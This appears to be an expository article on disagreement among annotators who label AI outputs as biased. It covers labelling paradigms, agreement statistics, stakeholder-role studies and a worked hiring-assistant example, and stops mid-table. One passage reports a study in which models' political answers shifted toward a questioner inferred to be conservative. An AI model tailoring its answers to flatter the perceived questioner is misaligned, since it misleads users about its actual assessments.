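# Disagreement about bias in AI outputs: what disputed labels reveal and how teams agree on a bias policy

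## What does it mean to label an output as biased, and how is disagreement measured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write text, answer questions or rank people can produce biased outputs. A common way to find them is for developers or researchers to show a sample of outputs to several readers and ask each reader whether each output is biased. These readers are called annotators, and they may be paid raters, members of the development team, users or clients. An annotator's judgment of an output is a bias label. Teams use bias labels to compare systems and to check whether a language model can judge outputs when there are too many for people to read.

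Annotators often give the same output different labels, which makes it a disputed case. The cause may be a lapse of attention, a vaguely worded rule or a real difference of opinion about what is fair. The labels alone show how much the annotators disagree and over which outputs, but not why. The figures are hard to interpret without knowing what question the annotators were answering.

### What annotators see

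An annotator usually gets an output, some context, a question and a fixed set of answers. In *DICES Dataset*, a study of chatbot safety, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) showed raters a conversation of up to five turns and asked them to judge the chatbot's last reply. One group of questions was about "unfair bias", meaning content that incites hatred against a person or group, and raters could answer yes, no or unsure. In *DyMT-ESB*, Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) gave annotators the user's query, the model's reply, the stereotype under test and written guidelines, and asked for a yes or no. In *Towards Fair Rankings* (2025), annotators read documents and chose between "male", "female" and "neutral", so the label recorded both whether a document was biased and in which direction.

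A bias policy is a set of written rules and examples for deciding what counts as biased in a particular system. Even a one-line definition partly determines which replies are labelled biased. Hida and colleagues include replies that normalise or reinforce a stereotype without stating it, so a reply that takes a stereotype for granted counts as biased under their definition. The same reply would pass the question that Aroyo and colleagues asked, because it does not incite hatred.

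Suppose a company is building a hiring assistant, a chatbot that answers questions and ranks applicants. Five people label six of its replies as biased (1) or not biased (0). One labeler is a requirements engineer, whose job is to specify what the system must do.

| Reply | Requirements engineer | Developer | Data scientist | User | Client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Women make poor engineers" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
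| B. A list of interview dates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C. "He" for an unnamed engineer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D. Advice on flexible hours, offered unasked to a woman | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E. A lower ranking for career gaps | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| F. A true statement that 80% of applicants are men | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The example illustrates arithmetic. It is no evidence about how developers, clients or people in any other role behave.

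### What counts as bias

Replies A and C could be labeled as stereotyping, which means attributing a trait or a place in life to a whole group. In *Bias in, Bias out*, Cui, Huang and Adel (2025) describe a model that learns to link "engineer" with men and "nurse" with women and then repeats the link in its text. Reply A contains an explicit stereotype, but an annotator has to decide whether the pronoun in Reply C is enough to count as stereotyping, because that reply makes no claim about women.

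Replies D and E may involve unequal treatment, which is harder to see in a single output. Cui and colleagues describe two common tests. Demographic parity requires a system to give favourable results to each group at the same rate, so an assistant that recommends 30 of every 100 men and 15 of every 100 women fails. Equalised odds requires the system's rates of true and false positives to be the same for each group. For example, it must wrongly recommend unqualified men and unqualified women at the same rate. Both tests compare rates across many outputs. An annotator who sees only reply D does not know whether the assistant offers men the same advice, so the label rests partly on a guess about replies the annotator has not seen.

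A third meaning, political slant, does not arise in the six replies, but researchers study it a great deal. One way to measure it is to give a model political questionnaires and place its answers on a left–right scale. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models all leaned left on three such questionnaires, but that an explicit cue that the questioner was a conservative Republican shifted the scores considerably. The slant in an answer therefore depends partly on who seems to be asking, which is one reason to show annotators the context. Another way is to assess how the model replies. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores replies on five axes: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, voicing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to engage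 without good reason. By this definition, a reply can be biased through emphasis alone, even if all its facts are correct.

That matters for reply F, which is true. Hida and colleagues instruct annotators to treat factual statements as unbiased unless they "unfairly characterize, devalue, or restrict a group". This rule settles many cases, but annotators must still decide what counts as unfair. In one disputed case from the paper, a user asked whether people with unconventional looks struggle more to find love, and the model replied that they may face more hurdles early on but that looks do not rule love out. Two annotators labelled the reply unbiased and one labelled it biased, although all three had co-written the paper and used the same guidelines.

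### Asking for an opinion or for the application of a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive labelling, and much of the later discussion relies on this distinction. Descriptive labelling asks for annotators' own views, and the result resembles an opinion survey. A researcher who wants to know what people find offensive needs labels of this kind. Prescriptive labelling asks annotators to set their own views aside and apply the one set out in the guidelines, which is what a company needs if it wants a system to follow its content policy consistently.

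To show the difference between descriptive and prescriptive labeling, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and received detailed guidelines. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

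| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 74% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 73% | 0.15 |

The control group had an official-sounding question and a definition, yet its members agreed no better than people giving their personal opinions, and they disagreed over much the same posts. Annotators who get little guidance seem to fall back on their own views, however the question is worded. The experiment concerned hate speech in posts written by people, so the exact figures may not carry over to bias in AI outputs. The kappa of 0.78 means only that 20 people could apply the guidelines in nearly the same way, and the guidelines could still be wrong about hate speech.

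The same split, such as the three-to-two vote on reply D, means different things under the two approaches. If the hiring team asked for personal views, the split shows how five people's opinions differ, and nothing needs correcting unless an annotator misread the reply. If the team asked whether D breaks its policy, either somebody misapplied the policy or the policy does not cover the case. Röttger and colleagues therefore describe disagreement under prescriptive labelling as "a call to action". They warn against collecting labels without choosing between the approaches, since the resulting labels are neither a proper survey of opinion nor judgments under a single rule.

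In practice, guidelines have gaps, and annotators fill them with their own judgement. The framing of a question can also change their labels, even when the underlying standard is the same. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which annotators judged, for example, whether an outfit matched a description or broke a dress code based on that description. They were less willing to report a violation than to report the features that made it one, perhaps because they were thinking of the penalty. Annotators may likewise answer yes less often to "Is this reply biased?" than to a neutral question about what the reply contains.

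*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators normally record a label without the guideline behind it, and proposes that they report both. This makes prescriptive labels easier to check. For example, it could show that two annotators who both marked reply E as biased relied on different rules.

### Agreement between pairs, and agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is pairwise agreement, the share of annotator pairs that gave an output the same label. Five annotators form ten pairs. All ten agree on replies A and B, so each scores 1.0. Replies C, D and E each split the annotators three to two. The majority forms three agreeing pairs and the minority forms one, so each of these replies scores 4 out of 10, or 0.4. Reply F, with a four-to-one vote, has six agreeing pairs and scores 0.6. The mean over the six replies is 3.8 divided by 6, or 0.63.

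It is hard to tell whether 0.63 is high or low, because people choosing between two answers by coin toss would agree about half the time. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) object to raw agreement for this reason. Its scale has no point that marks the absence of reliability, so only 100% has a clear meaning.

Chance-corrected agreement supplies that point. Among the most general versions is Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any number of annotators and tolerates missing labels. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

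α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed within outputs and Dₑ is the disagreement one would expect if the labels had no connection with the outputs. For the hiring assistant, Dₒ is 1 − 0.633, or 0.367. To find Dₑ, put all 30 labels into one bag, 14 ones and 16 zeros, and draw two without putting the first back. The probability that they differ is 2 × 14 × 16 / (30 × 29), which is 0.515. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.367 / 0.515, or about 0.29. Put differently, the team disagrees about 71% as often as it would if the labels were scattered at random.

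An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and a negative value means annotators disagree more than they would by chance. Hayes and Krippendorff consider better-than-chance agreement too low a standard for data that others will rely on, and use minimum values such as 0.80 or 0.70 in their worked example. The hiring team's alpha is far below both. The team has also labelled only six replies, so a different six could easily have produced a very different alpha.

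Many studies have people rate how biased an output is instead of whether it is biased. Alpha can then weight each disagreement by its size, so a 2 against a 3 counts less than a 0 against a 3. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five people rated 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale, and alpha was 0.76 when the points were treated as ranks but 0.48 when they were treated as unrelated categories. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, think weighted coefficients suit many labelling tasks better, but concede that their values are even harder to interpret.

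Papers on AI bias more often report kappa, in Cohen's version for two annotators or Fleiss' version for more. The idea is the same, but the estimate of chance agreement differs slightly; Fleiss' kappa for the hiring example is 0.26. Coefficients computed from the same labels can differ much more when one answer is rare, as "biased" often is. Hida and colleagues had three people label 125 replies. The agreement rate was 0.74 and Fleiss' kappa was 0.35, but Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected coefficient, was 0.76. These figures are consistent with roughly one label in six being "biased". At that rate, chance agreement is about 0.73 under kappa, since two people who nearly always answer "no" will usually agree, but about 0.27 under AC1. Hida and colleagues prefer AC1 for such lopsided data.

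All of these statistics assume that annotators work independently. In a later phase of their study, Hida and colleagues showed their annotators a model judge's label and reasoning for the replies on which they had disagreed with it, and asked them to review those replies. Kappa among the humans rose from 0.35 to 0.68. The researchers rightly don't treat this as a measure of independent agreement, because everyone had now seen the same argument.

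### Which outputs are in dispute

Alpha describes a whole set of labels. To find the disputed outputs, a team needs a figure for each one, and entropy is a common choice. If p is the share of annotators who chose a given answer, then

H = −Σ p log₂ p

with the sum running over the possible answers. The unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and, with two answers, reaches its maximum of 1 when the annotators divide equally. For a three-to-two vote it is −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4), or 0.97 bits.

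| Vote | Replies | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | A, B | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | F | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 3–2 | C, D, E | 0.4 | 0.97 |

An alpha of 0.29 doesn't show which outputs in this table received which labels. If the labels of A and C were swapped, all five annotators would label the pronoun as biased, and only two would object to the claim that women make poor engineers. Alpha would still be 0.29, even though the team would have a much stranger problem.

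The average also depends heavily on how many easy cases the sample contains. Without A and B, alpha for the remaining four replies is −0.06, so all the agreement beyond chance came from the two replies nobody would argue about. A team that added ten more routine replies like B, which everyone labelled 0, would raise mean agreement to 0.86 and alpha to 0.53, even though its annotators would be just as divided over C, D, E and F.

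Artstein, in a chapter on inter-annotator agreement, notes that a single coefficient for a whole dataset may hide variation between items and between annotators. He recommends using agreement studies to explore the data as well as to check that agreement is high enough. Different measures can also rank groups of raters differently. When Aroyo and colleagues compared agreement within racial and ethnic groups, agreement was highest among Latine raters by a standard reliability coefficient, but highest among White raters by entropy and by the share of raters choosing the most popular answer.

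Entropy also misses some differences between replies. C and D have the same entropy, though most annotators judged C unbiased and D biased. D and E have the same entropy and the same majority, but the client objected to D and the data scientist to E. Keeping the individual labels next to any summary preserves these differences. Entropy is also coarse for small panels. With five annotators and two answers, it can take only the three values in the table, and one change of mind would move reply F from 0.72 to either 0 or 0.97. Partly to avoid this problem, Aroyo and colleagues collected 104 usable ratings for each of 350 conversations. Most teams can't collect that many, and may not always need to. In the proceedings of NLPerspectives' *The 4th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* (2025), Pachinger and colleagues conclude from a manual analysis of toxic comments that five labels per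 text are enough to reveal meaningful patterns of disagreement. Five labels may therefore help a team spot disputed cases, but a three-to-two vote is not a good estimate of how a thousand users would divide.

### From poor quality to information

For a long time, researchers treated disagreement mainly as a sign of bad data. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace one influential line of work to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene, which assumes that every item has a single, unknown true label and estimates how often each annotator gets it wrong. Under that assumption, the user's lone 1 on reply F is probably an error. Hayes and Krippendorff similarly ask whether data reflect the things under study or the idiosyncrasies of the people who coded them.

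Aroyo and Welty challenged the idea of a single truth in 2015, and in 2023 Cabitza and colleagues formalised the alternative, called perspectivism, which treats differing labels as evidence of differing viewpoints. Language technology researchers have organised three competitions on learning from disagreement, in 2021, 2023 and 2025. Fleisig and colleagues add that the single-truth view drew support from an ambiguity in the word "bias". An annotator whose labels lie far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. A member of the group an output describes may know something the other annotators do not, in which case the average could reflect the others' prejudice.

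The older practice is still in use. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of how models' reasoning leads to biased answers, dropped two categories whose agreement stayed below a kappa of 0.3, on the grounds that the rest would give a more reliable basis for inference. This is reasonable for researchers who need a reliable measure, but a hiring team that applied the same cut-off would drop its bias question entirely and lose the four replies that most need discussion.

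A team can treat disagreement as information and still discard some labels. Aroyo and colleagues set out to preserve differences of opinion, but they removed 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, including people who finished suspiciously fast and people who gave every conversation the same label. Agreement with the majority is not a suitable test of quality here, because it would also remove sincere dissenters. Fleisig and colleagues point instead to control items that no reasonable person would dispute. The hiring team could use replies A and B this way. An annotator who finds bias in a list of interview dates has probably misread something, while finding bias in reply F may be reasonable.

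## Do people in different roles judge the same output differently?

In the hiring example, the user labels five of the six replies as biased and the developer labels only one. Those labels are invented, so they don't show that users are stricter than developers. Real labels are hard to find. Two searches of arXiv, a large online archive of research papers, found no study in which several of the five roles (requirements engineers, developers, data scientists, users and clients) label the same AI outputs for bias.

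The evidence therefore has to come from studies that compare two or three groups or examine one closely. Most of them measure which values matter most to people or which measure of fairness they prefer, or something similar, rather than whether they think an output is biased. These studies give good reasons to expect differences between roles but don't estimate how large the differences are. They also find wide disagreement among people in the same role.

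### Ranking values is not labelling outputs

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared three groups in the United States: 743 people who together matched the census, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) and 175 AI practitioners. Attention checks reduced the groups to 516, 607 and 140. Participants first picked the five most important of 12 values, which included safety, privacy, fairness and performance. They then rated the importance of particular values for AI systems that predict disease, predict whether a borrower will repay, match adverts to viewers or recommend films. Finally, they chose which of two conflicting values developers should put first.

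On average, practitioners rated the values as less important than the public did, but they put fairness among their top five more often. Both can be true because ratings measure how important each value is on its own, while picking five of the 12 measures priority. In the public sample, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked performance, privacy and accountability. When fairness conflicted with performance, the public split almost evenly, while practitioners leaned more towards fairness. These answers do not fit the idea that developers care about performance and the public about fairness.

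People's priorities also depended on the application. Across the three groups, people put performance ahead of fairness for the medical and film systems, but fairness ahead of performance for lending and advertising. But the application, the group and a range of personal characteristics together accounted for only about 12% of the variation in how people rated the importance of fairness.

None of these participants labelled an output. A developer could rank fairness first and still regard reply E, which gives a lower ranking for career gaps, as fair, reasoning that a gap means less experience. A client could rank fairness fifth and label the same reply as biased. Jakesch and colleagues did not examine how the groups interpret each value, and they note that people may agree that fairness is important without agreeing on what is fair. A survey like theirs can suggest how much a group would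 mind a biased output, but not which outputs the group would call biased.

Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, cover roles closer to those in the hiring example. They surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, most of whom had experience developing AI. However, they put developers and data scientists in one category (195 people) and requirements analysts and product managers in another (54 people), and had no category for users or clients. They asked people what they knew about ethical principles and what they did about them at work.

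Among the 307 participants with development experience, familiarity with the principles did not differ significantly between roles (p = 0.10, meaning chance alone would produce differences at least this large about one time in ten). Familiarity with governance initiatives, such as the EU's AI Act, did differ (p = 0.0008). People in different roles also described different work. Developers mentioned checking outputs and using more representative training data, testers looked for problems that affect vulnerable users, and managers wrote guidelines and trained staff. These are self-reports, and a tester who looks for harm to vulnerable users does not necessarily set a lower bar for calling something biased. But testers and developers probably bring different outputs to their team's attention.

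### When users rate the same outputs

In *Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge the same outputs, but all the participants were users. After poor-quality responses were removed, 2,179 participants remained. Each saw four pages of image search results, three of which earlier research had described as biased. One showed only men for "professor style" or "doctor", another only heterosexual couples for "weddings" or "romantic couples", and the third only white babies for "babies" or only white men for "CEO". The fourth page showed trees or flowers. Participants rated how harmful the bias was on a seven-point scale.

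The table gives the percentage of each group who rated a page as at least somewhat harmful.

| Participants | Professors or doctors | Weddings or couples | Babies or CEOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalised gender | 69.1 | 41.6 | 74.5 |
| Other gender | 45.2 | 23.5 | 56.0 |
| Marginalised sexual orientation | 67.1 | 47.2 | 75.9 |
| Other sexual orientation | 56.5 | 27.7 | 61.6 |
| Marginalised race | 54.9 | 27.6 | 62.9 |
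| Other race | 61.6 | 35.2 | 66.2 |

The gender and orientation differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the other characteristics they measured. Depending on the page, the odds of a higher harm rating were 1.56 to 1.89 times as high for people of marginalised gender and 1.25 to 1.84 times as high for people of marginalised sexual orientation. People who experienced discrimination more often in daily life also gave higher harm ratings on all three pages, as did people with friends or relatives of marginalised gender or orientation.

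Participants of marginalised races, by contrast, gave lower harm ratings to the pages of couples and weddings, and their ratings of the other two pages did not differ significantly from everyone else's, even though one of those pages was included specifically because of racial bias. Kingsley and colleagues are unsure why. Familiarity with algorithmic systems had no significant effect on the ratings of any page.

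The researchers also read 324 of the written explanations, 108 each from people who had rated a page harmful, harmless or neutral. Of those who found a page harmless, 47 judged the search engine only by whether the results matched the query, and 31 thought the results were diverse enough. Of those who found it harmful, 46 objected that whole groups were missing. Two people could therefore agree that a page of doctors shows only men but disagree about whether that is a fault in a search engine.

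The scale measured harm, so a participant could notice a bias and still give it a low rating. Asking whether the results were biased at all might have split participants differently. Still, groups of users differed by more than 20 percentage points on the same page, so it is hard to say how "the user" would label an output.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

Choosing how to measure fairness resembles labelling more than ranking values does, because the choice determines which results count as unfair. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 26 people without AI expertise to make the decisions that experts usually make about a credit-rating system. The participants chose which applicant characteristics to check for unfairness, which fairness measure to apply to each, and how large a gap to tolerate.

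According to Luo and colleagues, experts often check one or a few legally protected characteristics, such as gender or age, and apply the same measure to all of them. They commonly accept a gap if the less favoured group's success rate is at least 80% of the other group's. The 26 participants wanted to check many characteristics that the law does not protect, and they chose different measures for different characteristics. Their limits for acceptable gaps varied but were generally stricter than the experts' usual ones.

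Suppose the hiring assistant recommends 30 of every 100 men and 26 of every 100 women. The women's rate is 87% of the men's, so the assistant passes the 80% rule but would fail a 90% threshold. A data scientist and a user could understand these figures equally well and still label them differently.

In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 lay participants stated their fairness preferences before negotiating over them. None put demographic parity first, although it is the measure researchers use most, and only one chose equalised odds. Lay people may well differ from experts, but these participants did not agree on an alternative either, and no two of them set the same limits throughout.

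Neither result is a direct comparison of roles. Luo and colleagues had no expert group and relied on earlier research for their account of what experts do. Experts choose measures at work, under legal requirements and practical constraints, while the participants chose them in a session devoted to fairness. Some experts might also pick more characteristics and stricter limits if a researcher asked what they personally thought was fair.

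### What each role sees

If a developer and a user label a reply differently, one possible reason is that they see different information. A data scientist often works with rates across thousands of outputs, while a user sees the reply on the screen. The two may also know different things or have different things to lose. The reason matters because a team can easily show everyone the same information, but it can't as easily give them the same experience or interests.

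Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, came close to isolating the effect of information by showing the same people different views of the same models. They asked 24 machine learning practitioners to choose one of three models for flagging toxic comments on a social media site, and to choose again after each new view. Model A had the best overall accuracy. The researchers had trained model B to give the same verdict when only an identity word changed, for instance from "gay" to "white", and model C to work about equally well on comments about different groups.

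| What the practitioners had just seen | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 4% | 8% |
| Accuracy on comments that mention particular groups | 42% | 8% | 50% |
| Single sentences with the identity word changed | 29% | 67% | 4% |
| Results of their own tests | 38% | 46% | 17% |

Models B and C were almost equally fair by both the group measure and the single-sentence measure, with B slightly ahead on each. Yet half the practitioners preferred C after seeing group statistics, and two-thirds preferred B after seeing individual sentences. Everyone saw the views in the same order, so the later choices partly reflect what people had learned earlier. The practitioners were also choosing a model to deploy, which is a different task from labelling an output. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer looking at a dashboard and a user reading a single reply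 might disagree mainly because they see different information.

Users also judge outputs differently when they can compare them. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users look for and report harmful outputs from an image generator. In a trial, 45 students at a US university submitted 164 reports, 74% of which compared the results of different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until they appeared beside the images for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. A similar comparison would also let the hiring team's annotators check whether men get the advice in reply D instead of guessing.

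Statistics leave things out as well. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies. Eight of the practitioners had used toolkits that calculate fairness measures, and found that these gave only aggregate figures. One team turned to focus groups because the figures did not show why people with certain identities felt uncomfortable or offended. A data scientist might notice from the rates for reply E that the ranking disadvantages women, but see nothing in any table to suggest that the "he" in reply C would bother anyone.

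### What each role knows

Two people can understand the same reply differently. In the same interviews, a practitioner at a US company with few Asian employees said it was difficult to recruit people from Japan and Korea to judge whether the company's system used an offensive name for the sea between the two countries, which have a history of conflict over what to call it. A developer who did not know about the dispute would have no reason to label the output biased.

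This kind of knowledge is hard to convey with a label alone. In early trials for *WeAudit*, users often sensed that something was wrong but struggled to say what. One noticed that the images of "poor people" all showed the same style of dress but could not explain why this was a problem. The practitioners in that study wanted to know what the user had seen, why it was harmful and to whom, along with some information about the user's background. One practitioner's team had struggled to resolve conflicting ratings of chatbot bias and was considering putting the users who disagreed in touch with each other.

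Explanations help people understand why someone else finds an output harmful, but they do not always succeed. Deng and colleagues had 84 crowdworkers check the students' reports, and on average about 80% of the checkers could understand why the student found the output harmful. For a few reports, most checkers could not, although every member of the research team could. The researchers suspect that the students who wrote those reports belonged to marginalised groups with few members among the checkers, but they did not test this.

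People on the same development team also have different gaps in their knowledge. *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022), a review of earlier research, describes a case in which data scientists wrote the high-level requirements and concentrated on data and model testing, paying less attention to the business and the needs of the people it served. Requirements engineers, in turn, depend on data scientists' expertise in handling large amounts of data. On a bias panel, the requirements engineer might know why flexible hours are a sensitive subject in reply D, and the data scientist might know whether the assistant mentions them more often to women.

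*Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues, 2024) found a similar division in the Dutch public sector, based on interviews with 11 people about algorithms for tasks such as allocating benefits and detecting fraud. Developers took part in most decisions that affected fairness, often without enough guidance from people who knew the field. Managers relied on the developers' judgement about errors and bias, which one manager called "a bit of a grey area". The interviewees thought that end users and policy-makers often lacked the technical skill to interpret a model's limitations. One adviser pointed out that a person counted as a "true positive" may be a fraudster, or may simply have been unable to fill in the forms properly.

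All 11 interviewees were developers, managers or advisers, and some were also researchers. The claims about end users and policy-makers are therefore second-hand, and a social worker might have said that the developers were the ones who misread the cases. Citizens, the people whom the systems judged, hardly featured in the decisions. Clients are the role these studies cover least. The organisations that commissioned the systems, the nearest equivalent to the client in the hiring example, came up only as funders or as the source of the original request.

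The surveys give little evidence that technical knowledge changes how people judge bias. Familiarity with algorithmic systems did not predict harm ratings in the image search study, and familiarity with machine learning did not predict different priorities in the study by Jakesch and colleagues. People who knew about user research, by contrast, rated most of the values as more important. Knowledge of the people an output affects may therefore change judgements of bias more than knowledge of how the system works. The evidence for this comes mostly from interviews and single cases, and none of these studies gave some annotators the relevant background and withheld it from others.

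### What each role stands to lose

A biased reply can lose an applicant a job, damage a client's reputation and give a developer several weeks of extra work. These stakes could plausibly affect how each of them labels the reply, but there is less evidence for this than for the effects of information or knowledge. Deng and colleagues (2023) interviewed practitioners who described company pressures that discouraged them from involving users in the search for bias, including the risk of bad publicity and profit motives that worked against protecting marginalised groups. One said that a data scientist's graphs do not look like "a tangible risk to a business owner", whereas complaints from users do. These accounts describe what companies choose to investigate and fix, rather than how people judge outputs. A manager could agree that a reply is biased and still decide that correcting it is not worth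 the money.

A person's role does not always give them a reason to be lenient, either. Baldwin and colleagues asked 34 requirements analysts and product managers how ethical requirements affected their projects. Ten said that the requirements hindered the outcome to some degree, and 20 said that they improved it. The AI practitioners put fairness among their top values more often than the public did, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that developers simply defend their product.

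The most direct test concerns hiring. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, Yokota and Nakao (2025) showed 837 US crowdworkers the decisions of two hypothetical job-matching models on the same ten applicants and asked which model was better. Each person made 20 such choices. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each person gave to seven measures, three of them about fairness, and then grouped people with similar preferences. They had thought employees might care more than employers about equal treatment of Black and white applicants.

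Two large groups, which together made up 89% of the participants, showed no clear preference about fairness in either direction, and each had roughly the same mix of employees and employers as the whole study. The mix differed only in a group of 22 people who favoured similar recommendation rates for Black and white applicants. Fourteen of them were employees, about four more than expected from the overall proportions. This is weak evidence that having more to lose as an employee changes how somebody judges a hiring system.

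It is not strong evidence against the idea either. The participants had no job at stake in the exercise, and 94.8% of them had helped to develop a machine learning model, so they were not typical employees or employers. They also had to infer each model's fairness from a table of individual decisions. When Luo and colleagues asked their participants about fairness directly, the participants had a great deal to say. How much people seem to care about bias depends partly on whether anyone has raised the subject.

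### Separating role from demographics

Practitioners and the public differ in demographics and politics, which explains part of the difference in their judgments. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, women made up 40% of the practitioners and 52% of the public sample, and Black respondents made up 2.2% and 15%. Women and Black respondents tended to rate the values as more important, and their smaller share among practitioners explains about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings. Liberal respondents were more likely to prioritise fairness, and 52% of practitioners described themselves as liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the public. This political difference accounts for about 27% of the gap between practitioners and the public in how they evaluated fairness.

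The remaining difference may not be an effect of the job. The practitioners were also more educated, and most had answered an open call on Twitter, which may have attracted people with a particular interest in responsible AI. Respondents who reported discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness ahead of performance, but in the image search study, people who had experienced more discrimination gave higher harm ratings. Both findings can be true because the first concerns a general priority and the second concerns reactions to particular pictures.

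In the survey of development teams, familiarity with ethical principles differed significantly between women and men (p = 0.0003) but not between roles. Ratings also differed by demographic group in the DICES data, where all the chatbot raters had the same task. If most of a company's developers are men and most of its user panel are women, a gap between the two groups' labels could come from gender, role or both, and the labels alone would not show which.

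The hiring team's more basic problem is that it has only one person in each role. The user who labelled five replies as biased may be stricter than most users, and another might label only two. To find out whether its developers are more lenient than its users, the team would need to show the same replies, with the same context, to several people in each role, with a similar mix of backgrounds across roles.

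## Why do annotators disagree, and how can a team tell which cause is at work?

The hiring team split three to two on Reply E, which gave a lower ranking for career gaps, and the team's next step should depend on why they disagreed. Someone may have read the wrong line, which a debate about fairness would not fix, or the members may disagree about what is fair, which retraining would not settle.

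### Errors, unclear rules and different values

A task error is a label that results from misreading the output or the instructions. For example, an annotator might think that reply E ranks applicants by age when it does not. The team can correct the label, and if several people make the same mistake, it can improve the instructions or the training.

A policy is ambiguous when its wording lets careful annotators apply the same rule differently. Suppose the hiring team's policy forbids marking applicants down for "anything unrelated to the job". The developer thinks a career gap is related to the job because it means missing experience, while the user thinks it is unrelated because it is a fact about the applicant's family life. The team can fix this by rewriting the rule or adding an example that covers career gaps.

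A value difference is a disagreement that remains when annotators agree on the facts and understand the rule the same way. Two people could accept that applicants with employment gaps take slightly longer to settle in, and that most of these applicants are mothers. One might think that an employer may use any accurate predictor, and the other that an employer should not use one that disadvantages mothers. Rewording the rule will not resolve this disagreement, so the team has to discuss whose view its policy should follow, or how it could accommodate both.

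In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) use the same three causes, under slightly different names, to study AI safety labels. They object to majority voting because it treats all three causes alike. A vote would settle the label of reply E, but the vague rule would stay in the policy, and the next case about career gaps would probably split the annotators again.

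In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) divide the causes more finely, into five: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects, and concluded that problems which look alike in the labels often need different changes to the process. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) distinguishes an ambiguous task from an ambiguous text. One of its examples is a reclaimed slur, an insult that members of the insulted group have adopted for themselves. Even with a clear definition of hate speech, an annotator can't judge a post containing such a word without knowing who wrote it. As with reply D, the annotators need more context.

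The mix of causes probably varies from task to task. Xu and Jurgens describe a study of offensive language in which Sandri and colleagues (2023) sorted disagreements into sloppy labelling, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity dominated. The same may not hold for disagreements about bias in AI outputs.

A team that examines only its disputed cases will also miss some errors. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators can agree because they all misunderstood a concept or instruction in the same way. If all five members of the hiring team assumed they should judge only the wording of a reply, they would all pass an unfair ranking that was politely worded.

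Policy ambiguity and value differences are hard to separate, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a rule that asks for outputs that "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Nobody can make that wording precise without deciding whose idea of equality counts. The hiring team would face the same difficulty in defining "unrelated to the job". The vague phrase let the user and the developer each assume that the policy supported them, but the team would have to decide whether it covers career gaps, and either answer would favor one person's view over the other's.

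Some ambiguities are easy to resolve, though. If the policy doesn't cover stereotypes that the assistant merely quotes from an applicant's letter, annotators may be content with any sensible rule, so it is worth trying clearer wording before concluding that their values conflict.

### Disagreement about facts

People with the same values and the same reading of a rule can still disagree because they believe different things about the world. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) investigated how much disagreement about fairness comes from such beliefs. They surveyed 576 people in the United States about COMPAS, a commercial tool that judges use in bail decisions to estimate a defendant's risk of committing a crime. Participants rated how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information that the tool takes into account,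 on a seven-point scale.

The table shows the percentages for six of the features among the 196 participants recruited from a crowdwork site. The other participants gave neutral ratings.

| Feature | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95 | 3 |
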